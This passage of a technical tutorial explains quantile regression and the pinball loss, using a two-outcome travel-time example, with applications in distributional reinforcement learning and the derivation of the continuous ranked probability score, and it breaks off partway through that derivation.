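# Quantile regression loss and distributional prediction: why predicting a distribution can beat regressing a single expected value

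## What a model trained on squared error predicts, and what a distribution adds

Regression models predict a number, such as a price or a temperature, from available information. They are usually trained to minimise squared error, which leads them to predict the average outcome for a given input. Quantile regression instead uses the pinball loss, for which the best prediction is a quantile, which is a value that the outcome stays at or below with a chosen probability. A model that outputs many quantiles describes the spread of possible outcomes. This is one form of distributional prediction, which means predicting the outcome's distribution instead of a single number.

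Weather forecasters and economists have long predicted distributions. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, interest in them grew quickly after *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) reported large gains on Atari games. Engineers have since used distributional methods to steer stratospheric balloons and, in Sony's GT Sophy, to race simulated cars. These methods often work, but the reasons are less settled.

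### Means, distribution functions and quantiles

Suppose a trip across town takes 20 minutes with probability 0.6 and 60 minutes with probability 0.4, because a closed bridge sometimes forces a detour. The mean duration is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 36 minutes, but no trip takes 36 minutes. A distribution like this one, with two or more separate clusters of likely outcomes, is called multimodal.

The cumulative distribution function, F(y), is the probability that the outcome is y or less. For the trip, F is 0 below 20 minutes, jumps to 0.6 at 20, stays flat until 60 and there jumps to 1. The quantile function is the same curve read backwards: put in a probability τ, and out comes the value that the outcome stays at or below with that probability. Since F can jump straight past τ, the exact definition needs a little care. It takes the smallest value at which F has reached τ, which Valdenegro-Toro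 (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, writes as

F⁻¹(τ) = inf { y : F(y) ≥ τ }.

For the trip, this gives 20 minutes at every level up to 0.6 and 60 minutes at every level above it. The 0.5-quantile, or median, is therefore 20 minutes, and the 0.9-quantile is 60. No quantile equals the mean, but the mean is still the area under the quantile function, 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 36 minutes.

### Why squared error gives the mean

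Suppose a model must name one number c for an uncertain outcome Y, and the penalty is (Y − c)². Write μ for the mean of Y. Then

E[(Y − c)²] = E[(Y − μ)²] + 2(μ − c) · E[Y − μ] + (μ − c)²

= Var(Y) + (μ − c)²,

because E[Y − μ] is zero. The variance does not depend on c, so the best choice is c = μ. If the model also sees an input x, say the time of day, the argument applies to each x separately and the best prediction is the conditional mean, E[Y | x], the average outcome for that input. That is what squared error selects given enough data and a flexible enough model; a real network only gets near it.

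*Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) starts from another justification for squared error. If outcomes scatter around the prediction in a bell curve of fixed width, minimising squared error finds the model under which the observed outcomes are most probable. The bridge example badly violates that assumption, but the derivation above does not need it, because the mean minimises expected squared error whatever the shape of the distribution.

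The table shows the expected penalty for three guesses about the trip, under absolute error (the size of the miss) and squared error.

| Guess (minutes) | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 640 | 16 |
| 36 | 384 | 19.2 |
| 60 | 960 | 24 |

The best single guess is 36 under squared error and 20, the median, under absolute error, so the best prediction depends on which penalty is used. Guessing 36 still leaves an expected squared error of 384, the variance of the trip, which no single guess can remove.

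The best point forecast depends on the error penalty, which forecasters overlook more often than one would expect. Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price with many small values and a few large ones. One forecaster, the statistician, knew the process and always forecast the true conditional mean. Another, the pessimist, forecast 0.05 every day. The statistician had the lower squared error, 5.07 to 7.61, but the pessimist had the lower absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97. The best forecast under absolute error is the conditional median, which was a little under half the mean in this simulation, and forecasting it gave an absolute error of 0.86. Gneiting concludes that a request for a point forecast must specify either the penalty or the quantity wanted, and that forecasts should in principle be distributions. Common practice is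 some way from that. Of the 63 papers in the 2008 volume of *Monthly Weather Review* that scored point forecasts, 58 used squared error.

### Three ways to output a distribution

A quantile model outputs one number for each chosen level τ and is trained by minimising the pinball loss. A histogram model assigns a probability to each of a set of fixed bins and is trained as a classifier. A sampling model produces one possible outcome per run, so estimating its distribution takes many runs.

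For the trip, a good model with quantiles at levels 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 would output 20, 20, 20, 60 and 60. A good histogram would put probability 0.6 in the bin around 20 minutes and 0.4 in the bin around 60, and a good sampler would produce 20 about six times in ten. A simpler option, which Valdenegro-Toro describes as the most common, is to output the mean and variance of a bell curve. This works well when the outcomes form a bell, but here the curve would peak at 36 minutes, a duration that never occurs.

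### Randomness in the outcome and ignorance in the model

A driver who has made the trip a thousand times knows the odds of a closed bridge very well but still cannot tell whether it will be closed today, and more trips will not change that. A newcomer who has made three trips, each of 20 minutes, might reasonably conclude that the trip always takes 20 minutes. The chance of finding the bridge open three times in a row is 0.6³, or about one in five, so such a run is not very unusual. More trips would correct the newcomer's mistake.

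Machine-learning researchers call randomness in the outcome aleatoric uncertainty and the model's own ignorance epistemic uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is a general introduction to the distinction. Quantiles, histograms and samples describe aleatoric uncertainty. A model that had seen only the newcomer's three trips would output a distribution with all its weight on 20 minutes, and that output would not show how little data it was based on. Bellemare and colleagues make the same point about their agents: the distribution an agent learns describes the randomness in its interactions with the environment, not how well the agent knows that environment.

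The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on the information available. If the model receives the bridge's timetable as an input, it can predict with certainty which of the distribution's two peaks applies. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) makes the general point that whether uncertainty counts as reducible depends heavily on what one counts as knowledge. The Atari emulator that Bellemare and colleagues used is deterministic, yet in Pong their agent predicted a distribution with two peaks, because the exact timing of the reward depended on internal registers that the agent could not observe.

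Estimating the ignorance as well takes extra machinery. According to Valdenegro-Toro, it requires changes to the model's architecture or assumptions about it. A common recipe, which *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) credits to Clements and colleagues, is to train several quantile models and compare them. Suppose one model puts the chance of a closed bridge at 0.4 and another puts it at 0.2. Their quantiles coincide at every level up to 0.6, where both are 20, and at every level above 0.8, where both are 60. In between, one model gives 60 and the other gives 20. The variance between the models is 400 on that stretch and zero elsewhere, which averages to 0.2 × 400 = 80. That is the epistemic part. For the aleatoric part one averages the two quantile functions and takes the variance of the result, which is 256. The parts add up to 336, the variance of all the predictions pooled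 together. With more data the models should converge, the 80 should shrink towards zero, and the 256 should approach the true variance of 384. (The method has a wart: the averaged distribution includes a 40-minute trip, which is as impossible as a 36-minute one.)

### Returns, values and the temporal-difference update

Much of the evidence about distributional prediction comes from reinforcement learning, so its vocabulary is worth having early. An agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a reward and finds itself in a new state. The return is the sum of the rewards from some point onward, with later rewards counting for less:

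G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The value function V(x) is the expected return from state x, or, in a version that also depends on the action, the expected return after taking that action there. It is a conditional mean, like the 36 minutes. The part of the system that estimates returns is the critic. A scalar critic outputs one number and a distributional critic outputs a distribution.

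An agent could learn values by waiting until the end of each trip and averaging the returns, but returns are noisy and the wait can be long. Temporal-difference (TD) learning is quicker. After each step it moves the old estimate a little way towards the observed reward plus the discounted estimate at the next state:

V(x) ← V(x) + α · (r + γV(x′) − V(x)),

where x′ is the next state and α is the learning rate.

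The trip becomes such a problem if the reward is −1 per minute. The drive to the river takes 10 minutes, and the rest of the trip takes 10 minutes if the bridge is open and 50 if it is closed. The true value is then −26 at the river and −36 at home. The agent currently estimates −24 at the river and −30 at home, with α = 0.1 and no discounting (γ = 1) because the trip is so short. It drives to the river and collects a reward of −10. The target is −10 + (−24) = −34, the error is −34 − (−30) = −4, and the new estimate at home is −30 + 0.1 × (−4) = −30.4. This is closer to the true value, and the agent made the update before finding out whether the bridge is open.

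This update reduces the squared error between estimate and target, treating the target as fixed, so the estimate settles on an average of targets, as in ordinary regression. But the target contains another estimate, −24, which is wrong and will change. Bellemare and colleagues, borrowing a phrase from Sutton and Barto's textbook, say the agent must "learn a guess from a guess". Ordinary regression doesn't have this problem because the data supply the targets.

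A distributional critic carries the whole distribution through the same step. At the river the return is −10 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. The drive from home shifts both by −10, to −20 and −60, and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The two outcomes stay separate, whereas a scalar critic would keep only their average. In practice, *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) lists the rewards, the transitions between states and the agent's own choice of actions as sources of randomness. Bellemare and colleagues show this separation in Space Invaders, when several of the available moves fire the laser too early and eventually lose the game. For those moves, their agent's predicted distribution had a distinct lump at zero, the value of having lost, which an average would have blended with the returns from surviving.

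### The puzzle

That agent, C51, used only the mean of each predicted distribution to choose actions, taking the one with the highest mean apart from occasional random moves. Its predecessor, DQN, which predicted only the mean, chose actions the same way. Yet across 57 Atari games, C51's median score was 178% of a human reference score, against 79% for DQN. Bellemare and colleagues called it surprising that predicting distributions made any difference to a policy aimed at expected return.

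In *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Castro and Bellemare (2019) gave a distributional learner and an ordinary one exactly the same experience. They proved that the two learners' expected values remain identical after every update in many settings where the learner stores a separate entry for each state or uses a simple linear model. The two learners would then choose the same actions, so learning the distribution would bring no benefit.

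There are three views on why learning the full distribution might help a system that acts only on the average. The first is that acting only on the average is often the mistake. A traveller with a train to catch in 45 minutes needs the probability that a bridge is closed, and an average travel time of 36 minutes is no use to them. The second is that learning the quantiles and then averaging them can give a more accurate mean than learning the mean directly, at least when the environment is noisy. *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* (Rowland, Tang and colleagues, 2023) provides the main evidence for this view. The third, defended by Farebrother and colleagues, is that the gain comes from training with a classification loss instead of squared error, and that a model can have it without learning the distribution of returns.

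## The pinball loss and why its minimiser is a quantile

Squared error penalises overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally. The pinball loss penalises them at different rates, and the ratio of the two rates determines which quantile minimises the expected loss. The proof takes a few lines, and most of the loss's behaviour in training follows from it, including some that makes the loss awkward to use.

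### The loss

Let u be the outcome minus the prediction, so that u is positive when the prediction was too low. For a level τ between 0 and 1, the loss is

ρ_τ(u) = u · (τ − 1{u < 0}),

where 1{u < 0} equals 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. A prediction that is too low costs τ per unit of error, and one that is too high costs 1 − τ per unit. At τ = 0.9, each minute of under-prediction costs 0.9 and each minute of over-prediction costs 0.1. The graph is two straight lines of different steepness that meet at zero, hence the alternative names "check" and "hockey stick" function, both of which appear in *Fair quantile regression* (2019).

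The weights are easy to reverse. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) gives the correct formula, but the text just before it assigns the weight τ to over-prediction. That weight belongs to under-prediction, because outcomes should rarely exceed a high quantile, so when τ is high the loss must penalise guessing too low more than guessing too high.

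### The derivation

Suppose the outcome Y has distribution function F and the model must name one number q. The expected loss has one part for outcomes above q and one for outcomes below it:

L(q) = τ ∫_{y>q} (y − q) dF(y) + (1 − τ) ∫_{y<q} (q − y) dF(y).

Now raise q by a tiny amount h. Outcomes above q, which have probability 1 − F(q), are now h closer, and each saves τh. Outcomes below q, which have probability F(q), are h further away, and each adds (1 − τ)h. A few outcomes between q and q + h switch sides, but if F is continuous their probability shrinks to zero along with h, so they do not affect the slope. The slope of the expected loss is therefore

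L′(q) = (1 − τ)F(q) − τ(1 − F(q)) = F(q) − τ.

The slope of the expected pinball loss is zero where F(q) = τ, which is the τ-quantile. Because F never decreases, the slope is negative or zero to the left of that point and positive or zero to the right, so the point is a minimum and the loss has no higher local minima where training could get stuck.

At τ = 0.5 the loss is |u|/2, half the absolute error, and the minimiser is the median. This is why predicting 20 minutes for the trip across town did better than predicting 36 under absolute error.

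The slope of the expected squared error is 2(q − μ), where μ is the mean, and every outcome affects the mean in proportion to its size. The slope of the expected pinball loss depends only on the share of outcomes below q, so moving probability around on one side of the median doesn't change it as long as none crosses the median. Koenker (2017), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, calls quantiles "inherently local" for this reason.

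The derivation needs Y to have a finite mean, because otherwise the expected loss can be infinite for every q. But every distribution has quantiles, whether or not it has a mean. *Out-of-Distribution generalization of quantile regression with heavy tailed inputs* (2026) removes the condition by subtracting the loss of predicting zero. The difference ρ_τ(Y − q) − ρ_τ(Y) is at most |q| in absolute value, so its expectation always exists, and the best q is the same as before because the subtracted term does not depend on q.

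### Jumps and flat stretches

For the trip, F jumps from 0.6 to 1 at 60 minutes, so the equation F(q) = 0.9 has no solution, and one has to look at the slope on each side of a point. To the left of q it is P(Y < q) − τ, and to the right it is P(Y ≤ q) − τ. A value q minimises the expected loss exactly when the left slope is not positive and the right slope is not negative, which gives

P(Y < q) ≤ τ ≤ P(Y ≤ q).

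At τ = 0.9, the slope of the expected loss is 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3 just below 60 and 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 just above it, so the minimiser is 60. The table gives the expected loss at three levels.

| Prediction (minutes) | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.6 | τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 9.6 | 14.4 |
| 36 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 60 | 12 | 9.6 | 2.4 |

At τ = 0.9, a prediction of 36 is 16 minutes too high if the bridge is open, which gives a loss of 1.6, and 24 minutes too low if it is closed, which gives a loss of 21.6. The expected loss is 0.6 × 1.6 + 0.4 × 21.6 = 9.6. The row for 36 is constant because 36 is the mean, where the expected overshoot and undershoot are equal (9.6 minutes each), so changing τ doesn't change the expected loss.

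The column for τ = 0.6 is constant for another reason. F is flat at 0.6 between 20 and 60 minutes, so the expected loss has zero slope there and every value in that range is optimal. Steinwart and Christmann (2011), in *Estimating conditional quantiles with the help of the pinball loss*, prove that in general the minimisers are exactly the closed interval of τ-quantiles. The quantile function picks the smallest, here 20.

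Gradient descent need not end at the smallest minimiser. A model trained at τ = 0.6 could settle on 47 minutes, or on 36, and still have the lowest possible expected loss. The pinball loss can therefore lead a model to predict a trip time that never occurs, although in this example that happens only at exactly τ = 0.6. The minimiser is 20 at τ = 0.59 and 60 at τ = 0.61. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) uses a similar example, a uniform distribution with a gap in the middle, to distinguish two properties of a loss. A loss is consistent for the quantile if the quantile is always among its minimisers, and strictly consistent if nothing else is. The pinball loss is strictly consistent only when the quantile is unique, or when "the quantile" is defined as the whole interval of minimisers.

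### Other losses with the same minimiser

The pinball loss is one of a family. Gneiting proved that, under mild conditions, a loss has the τ-quantile as a minimiser if and only if it has the form

(1{y ≤ q} − τ) · (g(q) − g(y))

for some non-decreasing function g. *Deep Quantile and Deep Composite Model Regression* (2021) treats this theorem as the foundation of quantile regression. Choosing g(y) = y gives the pinball loss, and choosing the logarithm gives the pinball loss on logged outcomes.

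The logarithm is allowed because, as Durey (2015) points out in *An Introduction to Quantile Regression*, applying an increasing transformation to data transforms its quantiles in the same way. The 0.9-quantile of log-minutes is log 60, which converts back to 60 minutes. But the mean of the logged trip times converts back to about 31 minutes, five minutes below the true mean. A model trained on logged prices or incomes can therefore have its predictions converted back directly if it predicts quantiles, but they need a correction if it predicts means.

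Some summaries of a distribution, such as the variance, are not the unique minimiser of any expected loss. This is why models that output a variance estimate it together with the mean.

### From one distribution to data with inputs

In a sample of n outcomes, the slope of the total loss at q is N − τn, where N is the number of outcomes below q. Take five trips of 18, 20, 21, 23 and 60 minutes, and let τ = 0.7, so that τn = 3.5. When q is between 21 and 23 minutes, three trips are shorter than q and the slope is −0.5. When q is between 23 and 60, four trips are shorter and the slope is 0.5. The minimum is therefore at 23 minutes, the fourth-shortest trip. If τ is 0.6, then τn = 3, so the slope is zero between 21 and 23 and any value from 21 to 23 is optimal. Durey gives the median of 1 and 2 as an example of the same ambiguity.

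If the 60-minute trip had taken 600 minutes, the 0.7-quantile would still be 23, while the mean would rise from 28.4 to 136.4. The quantile's stability is reassuring if the 600 is a typing error, but less so if the 600 is real and the aim is to estimate an average.

Sorting a single list of numbers gives its quantiles, so no loss function is needed. With inputs, as Koenker says, sorting no longer works. If the input is the exact time of departure, each value probably occurs only once, so there is no list of outcomes to sort for that input. Minimisation still works, because we can replace the number q with a function of the input and minimise the average loss over all the data. The derivation applies to each input separately, so the best function returns the conditional quantile.

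Bassett and Koenker (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, did this for linear models. They chose the coefficients β that minimise

Σᵢ ρ_τ(yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ),

where xᵢ holds the inputs of observation i. Fitting a line to the median was already an old idea. Koenker traces it to Boscovich in the eighteenth century and to Edgeworth in 1888, but says that, as far as he knows, nobody had thought it interesting to fit the other quantiles.

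The fitted line splits the data in the right proportion. If the model has p coefficients including an intercept, and N observations lie strictly below the fit, then

N/n ≤ τ ≤ (N + p)/n,

provided that no more than p observations lie exactly on it. With 235 observations, two coefficients and τ = 0.9, either 210 or 211 observations must lie below the line. (Koenker's prose has the shares above and below the line the wrong way round at this point, so Dabney and colleagues are in good company.)

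### The linear programme

Least squares has a formula for its solution. The pinball loss has a corner at zero, so there is no such formula, but one can turn the problem into a linear programme, which means minimising a linear function subject to linear constraints. The method splits each residual into a positive part uᵢ and a negative part vᵢ:

minimise Σᵢ (τuᵢ + (1 − τ)vᵢ)

subject to yᵢ = xᵢᵀβ + uᵢ − vᵢ, with uᵢ ≥ 0 and vᵢ ≥ 0.

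Durey adds the condition that uᵢ and vᵢ cannot both be positive, but the condition is unnecessary because every optimal solution already satisfies it. If both were positive, lowering each by the same small amount would still satisfy the constraint and would reduce the total by that amount, since τ + (1 − τ) = 1.

A linear programme has an optimal solution at a corner of its feasible region. In quantile regression, a corner is a fit that passes exactly through p observations, where p is the number of coefficients. A straight line with an intercept therefore goes through two of the data points, and the remaining points affect it only by whether they lie above or below it.

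The choice of solver depends on the size of the problem. In *Quantile Regression in R*, Koenker uses a version of the simplex method, which moves along the edges of the feasible region, and suggests an interior-point method, which moves through its interior, for problems with more than a few thousand observations. Interior-point methods become very slow or run out of memory when there are as many inputs as observations, according to *A Pathwise Coordinate Descent Algorithm for LASSO Penalized Quantile Regression* (2025).

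### Engel's households

The standard example is a data set from 1857, named after the statistician Ernst Engel, on the incomes and food spending of 235 working-class Belgian households. *Quantile regression*, a page in the documentation of the Python statistics package statsmodels, fits a least-squares line and quantile lines at several levels to these data. The table gives some of the slopes and the food spending that each line predicts for households with incomes of 500 and 2,000 francs.

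| Line | Slope | Food spending at income 500 | Food spending at income 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.05 | 0.343 | 297 | 812 |
| τ = 0.25 | 0.474 | 333 | 1,044 |
| τ = 0.5 | 0.560 | 362 | 1,202 |
| τ = 0.75 | 0.644 | 384 | 1,350 |
| τ = 0.95 | 0.709 | 419 | 1,482 |
| Least squares | 0.485 | 390 | 1,118 |

The slopes rise steadily with τ, so the lines fan out. The gap between the 0.05 and 0.95 lines is 122 francs at the lower income and 671 at the higher one. Food spending varies much more among richer households, and a single line through the means cannot show that.

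The least-squares line also describes the typical household poorly. At an income of 500 it predicts 390 francs, about the same as the line for τ = 0.85, so most households with that income spend less. At an income of 2,000 it is below the median line. Koenker attributes the tilt to two outlying households that spent unusually little on food.

The mean is the area under the quantile function, so averaging the quantile slopes over all levels should roughly give the slope of the mean. Koenker makes this point but warns against relying on it when households differ as much as these do. The statsmodels slopes at ten evenly spaced levels from 0.05 to 0.95 average 0.548, while least squares gives 0.485. The two outliers probably have less influence on the average of the quantile slopes than on the least-squares slope.

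### Training by gradient descent

Linear programming requires a model that is linear in its coefficients. For a neural network one uses gradient descent, adjusting the prediction a little after each observation or small batch. For a single number q and a learning rate α, the update after observing y is

q ← q + α · (τ − 1{y < q}).

q rises by ατ when the outcome is above it and falls by α(1 − τ) when the outcome is below it, however large the error is. The rises and falls balance when a share τ of the outcomes lies below q, which is again the condition F(q) = τ.

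Suppose the current prediction for the trip is 36 minutes, with τ = 0.9 and α = 1. A 60-minute trip raises the prediction by 0.9, and a 20-minute trip lowers it by 0.1. The average change is 0.4 × 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3 minutes per trip, so reaching 60 takes about 80 trips. A 600-minute trip also raises the prediction by 0.9. Under the squared-error update from the previous section, even with α = 0.1, the same trip would raise the prediction by more than 56 minutes.

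The pinball loss is robust to extreme outcomes but not to extreme inputs. In a linear model, the update to each coefficient is the same signed constant multiplied by the input, so a household with a very high income still strongly affects the slope.

Because the pinball update ignores the size of the error, its steps do not shrink as the prediction improves. Suppose the bridge is always open and every trip takes exactly 20 minutes. With τ = 0.9 and α = 1, a prediction of 19.95 jumps to 20.85, falls by 0.1 per trip until it is back at 19.95, and then repeats the cycle indefinitely. Squared error avoids this because its steps shrink with the error. The difference is somewhat less noticeable when outcomes are noisy. The average pinball step is then proportional to τ − F(q), which fades smoothly to zero as q approaches the quantile if F is continuous, and the individual steps of squared error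 never quite vanish either. The problem should therefore matter most when the outcome is nearly predictable from the inputs. The usual remedy is to lower the learning rate over time. In a small gridworld experiment, Dabney and colleagues halved it every 2,000 episodes.

The loss finds the quantile of whatever number the model receives as its target, which can catch people out. *Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context* (2026) analyses a case where each input comes with M sampled outcomes. It is tempting to compute the 0.9-quantile of each sample and train on that number with the pinball loss at 0.9. But the sample quantile is itself noisy, and the loss then selects the 0.9-quantile of the noise as well. The resulting prediction is too high by approximately

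Φ⁻¹(τ) · √(τ(1 − τ)/M) / f,

where f is the probability density at the true quantile and Φ⁻¹ is the quantile function of the standard bell curve. If trips were spread evenly between 0 and 100 minutes and each sample held 25 of them, the prediction would be about 97.7 minutes when the true 0.9-quantile is 90. The bias is downward for levels below 0.5 and vanishes at the median. Training on the raw outcomes avoids it.

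### The Huber-smoothed version

Dabney and colleagues suspected that the constant gradient might limit performance in neural networks, and rounded off the corner. They used the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones:

H_κ(u) = ½u² if |u| ≤ κ, and κ(|u| − ½κ) otherwise.

The quantile Huber loss multiplies it by the pinball weights:

ρ_{τ,κ}(u) = |τ − 1{u < 0}| · H_κ(u).

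When the prediction is within κ of the outcome, the steps now shrink with the error. Further away, they have a fixed size as before, so outliers still have limited influence.

They tested both versions in QR-DQN, an agent that learns 200 quantiles of the return for each action. Using the best result during training for each of 57 Atari games, the median score was 199% of the human reference without smoothing and 211% with κ = 1, and the mean rose from 881% to 915%. Smoothing seems to help a little, but the unsmoothed agent already beat C51's median of 178%, so most of the improvement over C51 did not come from smoothing.

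The quantile no longer exactly minimises the smoothed loss, and the size of the discrepancy depends on the units. For the trip at τ = 0.9 with κ = 1, measured in minutes, the minimiser is 59.8 instead of 60, which hardly matters. Measured in hours, the same trips take a third of an hour or one hour, so every relevant error is smaller than κ and the minimiser is 54.3 minutes. In reinforcement learning the scale of the returns differs from task to task, so with a fixed κ the same agent may learn values close to quantiles in one game and rather different values in another.

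### Expectiles

The 54.3 minutes is the trip's 0.9-expectile. Expectiles come from applying the lopsided weights to squared error instead of absolute error, so the τ-expectile minimises the expected value of |τ − 1{u < 0}| · u². At τ = 0.5 it is the mean, just as the 0.5-quantile is the median. The loss is smooth, so training steps shrink near the optimum, and expectiles are unique even where F is flat. But they are as sensitive to outliers as the mean, and they have no simple interpretation as probabilities. Only 60% of trips, not 90%, take 54.3 minutes or less.

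### How close a nearly minimal loss gets to the quantile

Training stops somewhere near the minimum. For squared error it is easy to tell what that implies, because the expected error exceeds its minimum by exactly (μ − c)², whatever the distribution. An excess of 4 means that the prediction is 2 minutes from the mean. For the pinball loss, integrating the slope from the quantile q* to the prediction q gives

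L(q) − L(q*) = ∫ from q* to q of (F(s) − τ) ds,

which is the area between F and the level τ. How quickly that area grows depends on how many outcomes lie near the quantile.

If trips were spread evenly between 0 and 100 minutes, a prediction 10 minutes from the quantile would have an excess loss of 0.5, and one 1 minute away would have 0.005. The distance is proportional to the square root of the excess. For the actual trip at τ = 0.9, F jumps past 0.9 at 60 minutes, and the excess is 0.3 for each minute below 60 and 0.1 for each minute above. On each side, the distance is then proportional to the excess itself, so a small excess implies a closer prediction than in the evenly spread case.

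Steinwart and Christmann turn this into a theorem. Suppose that, for small distances s, the probability of an outcome within s of the quantile is at least b·s^(k−1) on each side. Then the distance between prediction and quantile is at most a constant times the excess loss to the power 1/k, and the constant grows as b shrinks. A density that stays above some positive value gives k = 2 and the square root. A jump at the quantile gives k = 1. If outcomes thin out towards the quantile, k is larger and the guarantee is weaker. The theorem also covers models with inputs, where it bounds the distance averaged over the inputs. It requires the outcomes to be bounded, a condition Steinwart and Christmann call crucial. They also show that a support vector machine trained with the pinball loss learns at the best rate any method could guarantee, under some standard assumptions about how smooth the quantile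 is.

The constant can matter more than the exponent. At τ = 0.61 the trip's quantile is 60 minutes, and F jumps past τ there, so k = 1. But between 20 and 60 minutes F is 0.6, only 0.01 below τ, so the expected loss is 9.76 for a prediction of 20 and 9.36 for a prediction of 60. A model can therefore be 40 minutes from the quantile with a loss only about 4% above the minimum, which would be hard to notice in a training curve. F is also often almost flat between the clusters of a multimodal distribution and in the tails, where outcomes are rare and the extreme quantiles lie.

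## From a few quantiles to a whole distribution

A pinball loss at one level trains one quantile. To describe a distribution a model needs many, and the usual way to get them is to give a single network m outputs, one for each level, and add up their losses. For an observation (x, y) the total is

ρ_{τ₁}(y − q₁(x)) + ρ_{τ₂}(y − q₂(x)) + … + ρ_{τₘ}(y − qₘ(x)).

If the network is flexible enough, minimizing the sum also minimizes every term. The outputs then converge to the same quantiles that m separate networks would learn, with little more computation than one network needs.

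Suppose five outputs for the trip across town, at levels 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, all start at 36 minutes. With a learning rate of 1, a 60-minute trip raises them by 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 minutes, and a 20-minute trip lowers them by 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Since 60% of trips take 20 minutes, the average change per trip at level τ is τ − 0.6, or −0.5, −0.3, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.3 minutes. The first three outputs therefore fall to 20 and the other two rise to 60. The two peaks appear because the outputs respond differently to the same data, and the network has no setting for the number of clusters.

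Network designers choose very different numbers of levels. QR-DQN, the Atari agent from Dabney and colleagues, has 200 per action. The forecasting model in *Toto 2.0* (2026) has nine, from 0.1 to 0.9. Its predecessor output a mixture of heavy-tailed, bell-like curves, which became numerically unstable as the developers scaled the model up and diverged when predictions came close to zero. Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) trained 999 levels at once in *TabICLv2*, a tabular foundation model. Such a model is pre-trained on many tables, then reads the known rows of a new table and predicts the missing values without further training.

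### Which levels to choose

The simplest way to turn m quantiles into a distribution is to give each one a probability of 1/m. Some choices of level then give a better approximation than others, and to compare them one needs a distance between distributions. Dabney and colleagues use the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the area between the two distribution functions. The area is the same if one measures it sideways, between the quantile functions:

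W₁(F, G) = ∫ |F(z) − G(z)| dz = ∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(ω) − G⁻¹(ω)| dω.

The 1-Wasserstein distance has the same units as the outcome. For trip times, it is the minimum average number of minutes that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

The quantile function of m equally likely points is a staircase with steps of width 1/m. The area therefore splits into m separate pieces, and on the piece from (i − 1)/m to i/m the task is to pick the height θ that minimises

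∫ |F⁻¹(ω) − θ| dω.

This is the absolute-error problem again, so the best θ is the median of the values that F⁻¹ takes on that piece. Because F⁻¹ never decreases, the median is the value halfway along, at level

(2i − 1)/(2m).

For m = 5 these midpoint levels are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The trip's quantiles there are 20, 20, 20, 60 and 60, which average exactly 36, the true mean. For m = 4 the levels are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, the quantiles are 20, 20, 60 and 60, and the average is 40. Five points succeed because the short trips have probability 3/5. Four points can only give them 2/4 or 3/4, and the better of the two leaves a tenth of the probability 40 minutes away from where it belongs, a Wasserstein distance of 4. The error in the mean can never exceed this distance. For the trip it is at most 20/m minutes, so 200 quantiles would leave it within 0.1. (In TD learning, where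 the targets contain earlier estimates, such errors can carry over from one state to another.)

*Toto 2.0* uses nine equally spaced levels from 0.1 to 0.9, and *TabICLv2* uses 999 from 0.001 to 0.999. These leave a slightly larger share of each tail unrepresented than midpoint levels would. The difference hardly matters with 999 levels, but it can matter with nine if outcomes have a long tail and someone averages the quantiles. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, the nine midpoint quantiles average 0.96 and the quantiles at 0.1 to 0.9 average 0.88.

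Minimising the Wasserstein distance to the data directly, instead of the pinball loss, fails when each input comes with a single outcome. The distance between m points and a single outcome y is the average of |θᵢ − y|, which treats all the points alike, so training would move them all to the median. For the trip, all five would end at 20. Dabney and colleagues prove more generally that minimising the expected distance to a sample need not minimise the distance to the distribution it came from. The pinball loss avoids this because each output has its own weights.

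### What the gaps between quantiles mean

Neighbouring quantiles at midpoint levels have a probability of 1/m between them, however many minutes apart they are. Outcomes are therefore more likely where the quantiles are close together and less likely where they are far apart. Dividing 1/m by the gap between two neighbouring quantiles gives a rough estimate of the density there. For the trip with m = 5, the gap between the third and fourth quantiles is 40 minutes, so the density there is at most about 0.2/40 = 0.005 per minute.

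That is a loose upper limit. Five quantiles cannot distinguish a city where no trip takes 40 minutes from one where a fifth of trips take between 20 and 60. Treating the quantiles as five separate points describes the first city, and joining them with straight lines describes the second. Adding more levels narrows the difference. With 999, at most about 0.1% of trips can fall between two adjacent quantiles.

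A prediction interval hides the gap. The trip's 0.05- and 0.95-quantiles are 20 and 60, so the central 90% interval includes the 40 minutes between them, although no trip ends in that time. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, give a similar two-peaked example and suggest reporting the regions of highest density instead.

### Scoring a whole distribution

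The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, compares a predicted distribution function F with the outcome y that actually occurred:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

A perfect forecast would step from 0 to 1 exactly at y. The score, for which lower is better, penalises any probability that F has accumulated below y and any that is still missing above y.

The CRPS is also twice the pinball loss integrated over all levels. To see this, consider the levels whose quantile lies below y, where the pinball loss is τ(y − F⁻¹(τ)). The distance y − F⁻¹(τ) is a sum of small steps dz from the quantile up to y. A given step at z counts for every level whose quantile is at or below z, which means every τ up to F(z). Adding up τ over those levels gives

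∫ from 0 to F(z) of τ dτ = F(z)²/2.

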